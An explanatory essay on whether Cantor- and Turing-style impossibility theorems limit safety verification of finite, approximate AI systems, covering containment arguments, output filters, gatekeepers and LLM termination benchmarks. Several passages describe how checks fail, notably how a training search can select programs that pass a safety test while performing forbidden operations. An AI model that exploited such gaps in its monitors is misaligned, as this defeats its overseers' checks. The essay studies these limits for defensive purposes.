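# Do Diagonal Impossibility Results Matter for Bounded, Approximate AI Systems?

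## What do diagonal results prove, and how are they applied to AI?

A diagonal argument proves that a list is incomplete by constructing an object that differs from every item on it. Georg Cantor used one in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. In 1936, Alan Turing applied the same method to computer programs to show that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input.

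Some writers on AI safety apply these theorems to advanced AI. They argue that because an AI system is a program, no general method can verify that such systems are safe, and that a system that reasons about itself cannot fully trust its own reasoning. Critics accept the theorems but doubt that they apply to real systems, because the proofs concern the worst case, unlimited resources and perfect answers, whereas real systems are finite, make mistakes and can work with rough models of themselves. Which side is right depends on what the proofs assume.

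### From Cantor's table to Turing's program

Suppose someone claims to have a complete list of the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and it begins like this:

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | … |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | … |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | … |

The digits down the diagonal begin 0, 1, 0, 1. Swapping every 0 and 1 gives a new sequence that begins 1, 0, 1, 0. It differs from sequence 1 in its first digit, from sequence 2 in its second, and from sequence *n* in its *n*th, so it appears nowhere on the list. Adding it at the top does not help, because the longer list has a new diagonal, which gives another missing sequence in the same way.

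Turing's version uses programs instead of sequences. A program is a finite text, so one can list all programs and give any program's text to any program as input. The table now has a row for each program and a column for each program's text, with a 1 where the program stops on that text and a 0 where it runs forever. A program that decides halting could fill in any cell.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a proof by contradiction. It assumes there is a program H that, given the text of a program *p* and an input *x*, always finishes and returns 1 if *p* stops on *x* and 0 if it does not. We can then use H to build a second program, G, which takes a text *p* and runs H on *p* with *p* itself as the input. G loops forever if H returns 1 and stops if H returns 0. G is an ordinary program with its own text, *g*, so we can run G on *g*.

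- Suppose G stops. It stops only if H returned 0, and that verdict means that G does not stop on *g*.
- Suppose G runs forever. H always finishes, so G must be looping because H returned 1, and that verdict means that G stops on *g*.

Both cases are contradictory. Everything in G apart from H is plainly buildable, so H cannot exist.

The theorem shows that every halting checker fails on some program, but it does not identify a program whose halting is unknowable. For any one program and input, either "yes" or "no" is correct, and a one-line program that prints the correct word decides that case, even if nobody knows which word it is. If we build G from a checker that never errs but sometimes fails to finish, either verdict on G would be false, so the checker never returns one and G waits forever. Anyone who trusts the checker can therefore work out that G never stops. Another checker can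 give that answer, though it will fail on some other program.

Half of the halting problem is also easy, because you can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But no method can recognise all the programs that never stop. This is a problem for safety, because a safety claim usually has the form "this never happens".

### Rice's theorem and programs that contain their own code

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. If a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, then some other program Q has it. (If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.) For any program M and input *w*, one can write a new program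 that first runs M on *w* and then, if that run ends, behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly when M stops on *w*, so anyone who could decide the property could also decide halting.

A program can fully describe itself. By Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, for any computable procedure *f* that takes a program's text and an input, there is a program *n* that returns *f*(*n*, *y*) on every input *y*. In other words, *n* carries out *f*'s computation on its own text. If *f* just returns the text it is given, *n* is a program that prints itself. It avoids an infinite regress by holding a template and printing it twice, once as quoted data and once as instructions.

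Robert Soare called the proof of Kleene's theorem "best visualized as a diagonal argument that fails", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the remark with a table whose entries are the behaviours of programs. In Cantor's table, the swap changes every digit on the diagonal, so the result cannot be a row. In Kleene's table, the diagonal is still a row after any computable transformation. Where that row crosses the diagonal, the entry must match its transformed version. So every computable way of rewriting programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

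The diagonal argument depends on self-description. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, imagine a verifier that takes any AI model's code and returns "aligned" or "misaligned". They then describe a model that contains the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model produces a misaligned output if the verdict is "aligned" and aligned outputs if it is "misaligned". The model has complete and accurate knowledge of its own code, but either verdict about it is wrong. The argument therefore rules out the verifier and, more generally, any perfect predictor meant to work on all programs.

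### The case for applying the theorems to AI

The best-known application is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They consider a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans, where D may be as complex as the state of the world. To show that no such function exists, they write a program, HaltHarm, that takes a Turing machine T (the standard mathematical model of a program) and an input I, runs T on I, and then harms humans. The simulated machine has no contact with the outside world, so the harm occurs exactly when T halts on I. A correct Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Containment, which means blocking harmful runs and allowing all others, would require such a function, so it is impossible too.

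The usual answer is that engineers do not have to judge arbitrary programs. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, observed in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a predictable program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though there is no general procedure for proving mathematical statements.

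This answer is good but incomplete. HaltHarm is a single program, and it is still undecidable whether it will do harm on a given input. The argument is therefore strongest against a system general enough to run whatever code its users or surroundings supply, and to act on the results. Engineers could know every line of such a system and still have no method for deciding which inputs will lead it to do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume this generality by requiring that a superintelligent machine be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine. They add that formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, and that the problems people would want a superintelligence to solve can't be restricted in this way.

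However, a universal program need not be dangerous. The paper assumes that a simulated machine harms nobody, so a universal program that simulates any machine it receives and writes the result to a log is harmless on every input. HaltHarm is dangerous because of the step after the simulation, which a designer can leave out or guard. CSER adds that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Melo and colleagues propose guarding a model's outputs with a filter. If the model always halts and a computable test can determine whether an output is acceptable, the filter can replace every rejected output with a safe default. The combined system passes the test by construction, and nobody has to verify the model inside it. This design requires extra computation and loses some accuracy. It also requires someone to specify the test, which Melo and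 colleagues regard as the main difficulty.

Other authors make weaker or broader claims than Alfonseca and colleagues. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey dozens of limiting theorems and conclude that the deductive ones, most of which rest on a general form of Cantor's argument, rule out 100% guarantees of security. This conclusion is modest and hard to dispute for a universal method. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues infer from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways.

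### Does it help that real machines are finite?

A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2^M steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever, so a large enough outside computer can decide whether it halts. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) tries to rule out this exception for finite systems. It argues that Rice's theorem blocks verification over infinite domains and that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 blocks it over finite ones.

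Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations among them. A hardware configuration can be represented this way. Sentences of first-order logic can speak of "all objects" and "some object" and of how objects relate. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof again uses the halting problem. For each Turing machine, one writes a sentence that describes a complete run as a grid of moments and tape cells, beginning with the input and ending in a halting state. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the machine halts. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) gives a computer-checked proof that starts from a string-matching puzzle as hard as the halting problem.

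The theorem has to cover finite structures of every size. A machine may run for any number of steps before it stops, so no one can compute in advance how large a grid to search. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling also prove that the problem becomes decidable once the domain is fixed and finite, because only finitely many structures then differ in any way that matters, and an algorithm can try them all. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the problem is decidable for any single fixed structure. It is also decidable over all structures up to a fixed maximum size, and therefore for a system with a fixed hardware limit.

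For a system of fixed size, the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires. With one two-place relation, there are 2^(n²) structures on *n* objects, which is about 33.5 million for five objects and about 10^30 for ten. Melo and colleagues note that a neural network with an input of L bits has 2^L inputs to check, or about 10^301 for 1,000 bits. They add that checking a finite computer this way takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. Gumbau Mezquita proves that verification is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, even over one fixed structure. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and most theorists believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. But this result, too, is about a whole class, here all the specifications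 one might want to check, and it doesn't establish how hard any particular specification is to check.

Gumbau Mezquita's other defence is that an AI may rewrite itself, so a certificate for its current configuration does not cover later ones. The supporting theorem considers an update rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some further conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even engineers who know the current version is safe have no algorithm for deciding whether the next one will be.

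That inference does not hold in general, and the paper itself contains a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it returns an output on every input, and the update restricts each program so that it can respond only to input 0. No updated program is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidability in the theorem came from not knowing whether the current version was safe. Under some other update rules, the question is undecidable even for programs known to be safe, so the worry remains for a system that may rewrite itself in any way and grow without limit. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem need not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes.

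### What the theorems require

Alfonseca and colleagues define a solution to a problem as an algorithm that finishes on every instance and returns the correct yes or no answer. This definition, together with the idealised machines it relies on, includes four conditions.

- One method has to serve all programs. Turing's proof fixes H first and then builds the program that defeats it.
- The method may never err. A checker that is wrong about G and right about everything else does not contradict the theorem.
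- It has to answer every time. If H may abstain, by answering "don't know", it can do so on G and remain correct.
- Resources are unlimited. The programs under examination may use any amount of time and memory. So may the checker, which makes the theorem stronger on that side, since faster hardware would not rescue H.

Each of the main replies gives up at least one of these. One reply is that hard cases may be rare. The theorems guarantee that every checker fails in the worst case, meaning on at least one instance of the problem. They do not settle how often it fails in typical cases, which depends on how instances are drawn. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate solutions with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. This reply gives up perfection, either by tolerating errors or by letting the checker abstain.

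Another reply is that real machines are bounded. This removes undecidability for the system being checked, but the checker is bounded too, and an exhaustive search is useless if it would outlast the universe. A theorem by Panigrahy and Sharan bears on the separate mathematical question of whether some diagonal limit returns when both the system and the checker have limited time.

An agent that reasons about itself needs some model for predicting its own outputs or those of its successors. The diagonal argument rules out a model that is both perfect and fully general, but an approximate one may be enough to act on, much as people plan their week without predicting every thought they will have. It is less clear that approximation is enough for an agent that acts only on proofs. By Löb's theorem, such an agent cannot prove its own proof system sound, so it cannot readily approve a successor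 that reasons the same way. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

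## Are the undecidable cases rare among the programs that matter?

Turing proved that every halting checker fails on at least one program. If a checker failed only on programs that nobody would write or run, the theorem would hardly matter in practice. Whether such a checker exists depends on which programs one counts and how one counts them.

### Almost every Turing machine is easy to judge

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, describe an algorithm that solves the halting problem for almost every Turing machine. Their machines have a tape that starts at a left-hand edge and continues forever to the right, with a 0 or a 1 in each cell. A head reads one cell at a time. The machine has *n* ordinary states and a separate halt state. For each state and each symbol it can read, one instruction gives the symbol to write, the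 direction to move and the next state.

An *n*-state program therefore has 2*n* instructions, each with 4(*n* + 1) options, so there are (4(*n* + 1))^(2*n*) such programs. A set of programs has asymptotic probability one if its share of all *n*-state programs approaches 100% as *n* grows.

Some of these programs plainly never halt, because none of their instructions leads to the halt state. Each instruction in such a program has only 4*n* options, so their share of the total is

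(4*n*)^(2*n*) / (4(*n* + 1))^(2*n*) = (*n*/(*n* + 1))^(2*n*).

This proportion is 14.9% for ten states and approaches 1/e², about 13.5%, as the number of states *n* grows. A checker can settle all these cases by reading the instructions.

To raise the share of machines decided from 13.5% to nearly all, Hamkins and Miasnikov run each machine on a blank tape until it halts, moves off the left edge or repeats a state. One of these must happen within about *n* steps. If the machine halts, the answer is "yes". If it moves off the edge, the computation breaks down without reaching the halt state, so the answer is "no". If it repeats a state first, the algorithm gives no answer.

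Abstentions become rare because a machine with many states seldom returns to an earlier state in its first steps. The instruction for each new state is independent of the earlier ones, and half of the possible instructions move the head left. The head's early moves therefore resemble a random walk that starts at the leftmost cell of the tape. Half of all programs fall off at their first step. Only about 8% of such walks are still on the tape after 100 steps, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that the share eventually shrinks to zero.

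So the theorem is true mainly because almost every random machine runs off the end of its tape before it computes anything. A checker that always answered "never halts" would also be right about almost all of them. If the tape extends forever in both directions, the machine can't run off it and the proof fails, although both kinds of machine can compute the same things. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory and leave the two-way case open, where they can guarantee only the 13.5%.

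They also compare their result with counting C++ programs. If texts with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing, almost every program does nothing, and almost every question about programs becomes easy.

### Hard programs need not thin out

One way to avoid this problem is to require a programming language in which not too many of the programs are junk. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) uses optimal machines, which are languages whose programs are bit strings and are nearly as short as possible. For any other language, there is a constant *c* such that whenever a program of *L* bits in that language produces an output, some program of at most *L* + *c* bits in the optimal language produces the same output.

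In such a language, every algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer on a share of programs that stays above some positive level as the programs get longer. The same is true of algorithms that toss coins.

The proof shows that a very good checker would give an impossibly short description of a number. Let *K* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that halt. Anyone who knows *K* and *n* can run all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *K* of them have halted, and then know that the rest never will. They can then list every output these programs produce and pick a string that isn't on the list. That string has no description of *n* bits or fewer, but it can be computed from *K* and *n*, so *K* cannot have a description much shorter than *n* bits.

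Suppose a checker fails on about one program in 2^*d*. Counting its "halts" verdicts gives *K* to within roughly 2^(*n*−*d*), so about *n* − *d* more bits are enough to correct the count. This describes *K* in about *d* bits fewer than *n*, not counting the few needed to state *d*. That is a contradiction when *d* is large, so the failure rate can't shrink to zero.

The theorem rules out a failure rate that tends to zero, but the rate can still be too small for any user to notice. Any optimal language can be changed so that every program has twenty extra zeros in front and every string that doesn't begin with twenty zeros halts at once. The new language is still optimal, because its programs are only twenty bits longer. A checker that answers "halts" for every string that doesn't begin with twenty zeros fails on at most about one string in a million.

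Bienvenu and colleagues also find a difference between checkers that may err and checkers that abstain instead. For any target failure rate, some checker that may err does better than the target at infinitely many program lengths, though not at every length. In some optimal languages, there is a target that no abstaining checker can beat at infinitely many lengths.

### Measurements on random programs and C code

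These theorems leave the actual rate open, so some researchers have measured it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether to let submitted programs run. A program is unsafe if it ever performs a forbidden operation. The experiment used random programs for a simple machine with a few registers that hold numbers. It drew 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all. The gatekeeper ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed a forbidden operation by then.

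Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs at length 4 but 30.2% of them at length 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. In the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Random programs that do harm usually do it almost immediately; the median first violation came between steps 2 and 6. Pérez-Acle concludes that adversarial programs cause the obstruction and that typical programs rarely show it.

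Running programs for more steps did not remove every kind of error. Pérez-Acle also tested confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same sequence whichever of two secrets it receives. The test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, however long it ran. At the two longest cut-offs checked, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so the two records differed wherever the test stopped.

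*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on programs that people had written or collected for a purpose. The models were given 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification software, and asked whether each one stops on every possible input. About a third of them do not. GPT-5's answer for a program counted only if ten sampled answers agreed. It reached F1 scores of 0.98 on terminating programs and 0.96 on non-terminating ones (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, with 1 as a perfect score). Under the competition's scoring rules, it would have come second, behind a specialised tool called PROTON.

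A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states with a loop that the program can follow forever. A conventional verifier checked the graph. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts came with a valid witness, and none of the failures were due to bad formatting. The gap was smaller on 40 short programs, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced valid graphs on 80% of first attempts. When it could instead give a formula for the inputs that make the program run forever, it succeeded on 87%.

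In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025. They used 100 termination tasks from the same competition, half of them with non-terminating programs. Without writing out its reasoning, the model correctly classified about 98.5% of the terminating programs and 89.0% of the others. Its accuracy fell to 70.0% on non-terminating programs of 101 to 400 lines, though few programs were that long. Bayer and colleagues did not ask the model for witnesses.

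One of their examples is a short program that takes any positive whole number and subtracts 2 until it reaches 0. An odd number skips past 0 and wraps round to the largest value the machine can store, which is also odd, so the program runs forever. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, identified the wrapping but still classified the program as one that always stops.

Both kinds of measurement work only on programs whose correct answer is known. Pérez-Acle excludes the programs that the reference methods could not settle, and every SV-COMP program used here comes with an established verdict. This leaves the hardest programs out of the samples, so the true failure rates may be higher.

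### How program analysis works around Rice's theorem

Users of a model that is right 97% of the time still don't know which 3% of its answers to distrust. Program analysis researchers, who build tools to establish what programs do, usually require correct answers and accept other limitations. For example, many of their tools give no answer in some cases.

In 1949, Turing described how to prove that a program terminates by finding a whole-number quantity that never falls below zero and gets smaller on every pass through a loop. Suppose a loop runs while *x* and *y* are both positive, and each pass either subtracts 1 from *x* and adds 1 to *y*, or just subtracts 1 from *y*. Neither variable falls on every pass, but 2*x* + *y* always drops by exactly 1, so the loop must end. Such an argument is usually easy to check but can be very hard to find, and a tool that finds none reports "unknown".

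Language models can help prove that programs terminate by guessing loop bounds. In *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (2026), a model proposes an upper limit on the number of times a loop can run, and a formal checker accepts or refutes it. If the checker refutes the limit, the model gets feedback and tries again. The system proved that 152 of 171 benchmark programs terminate. A bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof, so the model's error rate matters much less than it would without the checker.

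Abstention means that some safe programs never get approval. Pérez-Acle shows how to build one for any checker that never certifies an unsafe program. Like Turing's G, the program does the opposite of the verdict on it. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The checker never certifies it, so it searches forever and does no harm. The program is not much longer than the checker. For four simple checkers, Pérez-Acle's construction added fewer than 950 characters to the checker's code.

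The other approach is to accept only programs that their developers have made checkable. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside the kernel. Its verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the supplier has to attach a proof that the recipient's machine can check. Either way, the developer of a rejected program has to rewrite it or supply a better proof, even if the program was safe.

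Pérez-Acle measured this loss on every possible machine of a simple finite kind, using a very crude rule that admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The share admitted by a similar rule for confidentiality, which bans publishing anything, fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better analysis would reject fewer safe programs, but the decline with size is a concern because the programs people want to check are much larger than these machines.

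### Programs that people or searches have selected

Programmers write programs for a purpose, which often makes them easier to check than programs drawn at random. Someone who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it will end, and a tool may be able to recover that reason. Sultan and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the good scores on SV-COMP, whose programs come from community contributions and were not designed to be adversarial.

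Selection can also make missed programs more common. At length 24 in Pérez-Acle's sample, about one program in 200 was unsafe but still passed the 8-step test, so a search through a million such programs would encounter roughly 5,000 that the test missed. If the forbidden operation improved a program's score, a search for the highest-scoring program that passes the test would tend to pick one of these. Missed programs could then make up close to 100% of the programs selected, even though they are 0.5% of the population.

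A search for high-scoring programs can find ones that a checker gets wrong whenever the reward favours something the checker misses, even if no one intends this and the search has no model of the checker. Training a neural network is also a search for high scores, so a failure rate measured on random programs, or even on ordinary human code, does not carry over to what training produces. The argument that undecidable cases are rare is therefore strongest for code from cooperative authors and weakest where something selects programs for passing the check.

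### The Riemann hypothesis as a halting problem

Hard programs can also be short and natural. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to an elementary inequality. For a whole number *n*, let σ(*n*) be the sum of its divisors and let *h* be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true exactly when

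σ(*n*) ≤ *h* + e^*h* · ln *h*

for every *n* from 1 upwards. For *n* = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A program of a few lines can try 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stop if it ever finds a number that breaks the inequality. It halts exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is false.

Until November 2026, nobody knew whether this program would halt. A random sample of programs would almost certainly not contain it, but a student could write it in an afternoon. Running it for longer would not have settled the question. Pérez-Acle tried the same thing with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which the paper lists as open. A program that performs the forbidden operation if it finds a counterexample passed every test, up to a million steps.

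The answer for the Riemann program came from number theory. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found a proof working with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written checker checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

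We now know that the program never halts, which had been an open question for as long as anyone could have written the program. No single program is undecidable, so if an engineer can't tell whether a particular system is safe, Turing's theorem doesn't imply that nobody ever will. The program was only a few lines long but needed a proof of millions of lines, although a computer could then check that proof quickly. No computable function of a program's length bounds how long such proofs may have to be.

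No algorithm can recognise every program that runs forever, so any fixed, sound proof system misses some of these programs. One of them searches the system's proofs and halts if it finds a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that this program runs forever. A stronger system can prove it, but the same construction gives a new program that the stronger system cannot prove runs forever.

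## Does the limit return when time and memory are bounded?

Undecidability depends on programs that may run forever. If a machine has a fixed amount of memory, or an operator stops it at a deadline, a large enough computer can answer any yes-or-no question about what it will do. But the answer may take too long to be useful, and a time-bounded version of the diagonal argument shows that no checker is both always right and fast on every program.

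### Efficiency and computability

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so the question that usually matters is how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, *n*. Theorists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows like a polynomial, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^*n*. For *n* = 100, the first is 10,000 and the second is about 10^30. The essay is about philosophy in general, not AI alignment, but two of its arguments are relevant to the theorems discussed here.

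No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered the narrower question of whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can decide this by trying all of the roughly 2^*n* strings of that length and checking whether any of them is a valid proof. For *n* = 1,000, the search would take longer than the stars will last. However, Gödel saw no obvious reason why a much faster method could not exist. If a machine needed only about *n* or *n*² steps, he wrote, it could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians could choose a very large *n*, and if the machine found no proof, they would have no reason to think about the problem further.

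If we allow any polynomial in place of *n*², Gödel's question becomes the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, even if they are hard to find. Aaronson says that if P = NP, mathematics would be mechanical for all practical purposes. Turing's theorem would still be true, but it would have little effect on mathematicians' work.

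The other argument is about the Turing test, which a program passes if a judge who exchanges messages with it can't reliably tell it from a human. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no program can match a human mathematician. But suppose that no judge ever needs more than 10^20 bits of conversation. A finite table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply beside each. A program that looked up its replies in the table would pass, so computability theory can't rule out a program that passes. The table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe. To keep his conclusion, Penrose would have to claim that every program that passes needs exponential resources, and Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for that.

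The same trick shows that a perfect, though useless, safety checker exists for all programs of up to a million bits. It is a table listing the correct verdict for each program.

### A machine with 300 bits of memory

Since a machine with *m* bits of memory has only 2^*m* states, a checker can settle whether it halts by running it for 2^*m* steps. The checker doesn't need to store the states it has seen, only to count the steps, which takes about *m* more bits. But running that many steps may take an enormous amount of time.

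For *m* = 300, which is less than 38 bytes, the bound is about 2 × 10^90 steps. A computer running 10^18 steps a second would take about 6 × 10^64 years to run that many.

Some machines do run for close to 2^*m* steps before stopping. A program that counts from 0 to 2^300 − 1 and then stops visits nearly every state first, but reading its code is enough to see that it will stop. A checker that reasons about programs can therefore be faster than one that only runs them, though we can't tell how much faster from the bound of 2^*m* steps.

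### The diagonal argument with a clock

Suppose a checker correctly decides whether any given program stops within *T* steps, and always takes far fewer than *T* steps to do so. As with Turing's G, we can build a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. Because the checker is quick, the program has time to do this within *T* steps, which makes the verdict wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes take about as long as running the program for *T* steps.

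This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It states, roughly, that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more time. For example, some problems can be solved in *n*³ steps but not in *n*², and some in 2^*n* steps but not in any polynomial number. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Pérez-Acle derives a version for the gatekeeper's problem. If the rules apply only to a program's first *T* steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case, but any method that is always correct must take almost *T* steps on at least one program.

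A checker that may abstain can avoid the contradiction. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan examine what a checker loses by abstaining and define three properties.

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. On each instance of a task it answers correctly or says "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may be wrong, and a system can be accurate without anyone trusting it.
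- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has a non-zero chance of solving it too.

Their main theorem is that no system has all three. They prove it for checking whether programs always stop, for planning, and for finding routes through networks. They extend it to every property that Rice's theorem covers, such as entering a harmful state, provided that the system always finishes and that a program does not gain the property just by running the system.

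In the version with a time limit, a program contains the code of an AI system A and runs A on the question of whether this same program stops within *T* steps. The program stops if A answers "does not stop in time" and otherwise loops forever. If A gives that answer early enough, the program stops within *T* steps, so the answer is false. If A answers "stops in time", the program loops forever, so that answer is also false. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know" unless it runs for more than *T* − *c* steps, where *c* is a small constant that covers the program's steps outside A.

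People who trust A can do better. They know that A won't make a false claim, so they can conclude in a few lines that the program does not stop within *T* steps. This proof is equally short for every *T*. (The program itself need not be short, because it includes the whole of A.)

For *T* = 10^12, a number that takes 40 bits to write, A would need almost a trillion steps to settle the question, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. With 50 bits, *T* can be 10^15, and A needs more than 11 days. With 60 bits, it can be 10^18, and A needs about 32 years. The number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the question, and we can prove this without assuming anything about P and NP.

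This is a real limit, but "human-level reasoning" is a misleading name for what A lacks. People can answer because the program does not depend on what they say. If the program used a person's verdict instead of A's, that person would have the same problem. A second AI system that trusts A can also solve A's case as easily as a human can. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming that humans reason better than machines in general. Their definition also requires a system to match humans on every instance, so a system that failed only on this case would not meet it, even if it surpassed every mathematician on all the others.

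A new version of A, trained to handle this program, would fail on another program built from the new version's code. A also cannot assume that it is accurate and reason as the people do, because its answer would then be false. Löb's theorem describes this difficulty for systems that act on proofs, and Andrew Critch has proved a version for proofs of limited length.

### Allowing for some error

Real systems make mistakes, so Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the accuracy requirement to calibration. If A answers randomly and has probability *p* > 0 of answering "halts" for a program, the program's true probability of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. The same rule applies to "does not halt".

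A program can defeat such a system by running A on the program itself many times to estimate *p*, the probability that A outputs "halts". The program loops forever if *p* seems to be above one half and stops if *p* seems to be below. If A outputs "halts" 70% of the time, the program halts with a probability of at most 1%. If A does so 30% of the time, that probability is at least 99%. At exactly 50%, the sampling rarely reaches a decision, so the program usually runs forever. A stays calibrated only if it never outputs "halts", and in that case the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

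The result applies even when the probabilities are allowed large errors, but only if they must be roughly right for every program. Forecasters usually mean something weaker by calibration. They are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they predicted a 70% chance of rain, even if they were badly wrong about a particular day. The theorem does not settle whether a system could be calibrated in that sense over the programs it actually encounters.

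Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern the worst case and that a system subject to them could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that general-purpose systems may well encounter tasks that involve calls to themselves. This is plausible for AI agents that write and run code that calls the same model. But the proof also requires the code to act contrary to the model's answer, and there is ordinarily no reason to write code that does this.

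### Limits that rest on conjectures

The programs in these proofs are contrived, and engineers often ask a different kind of question, such as whether any input makes a neural network produce a forbidden output. Anyone given such an input can confirm it by running the network once, so the question is in NP. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that such questions are NP-complete for a common type of network, so an efficient method for answering all of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

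Nobody has proved that no such method exists, though almost all complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ. Diagonal arguments alone can't settle the question. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered giving every program instant answers to some fixed set of questions. An ordinary diagonal argument still works with this help, whichever set is chosen. But P equals NP with some sets and not with others, so an argument that works for all of them can't determine whether P equals NP.

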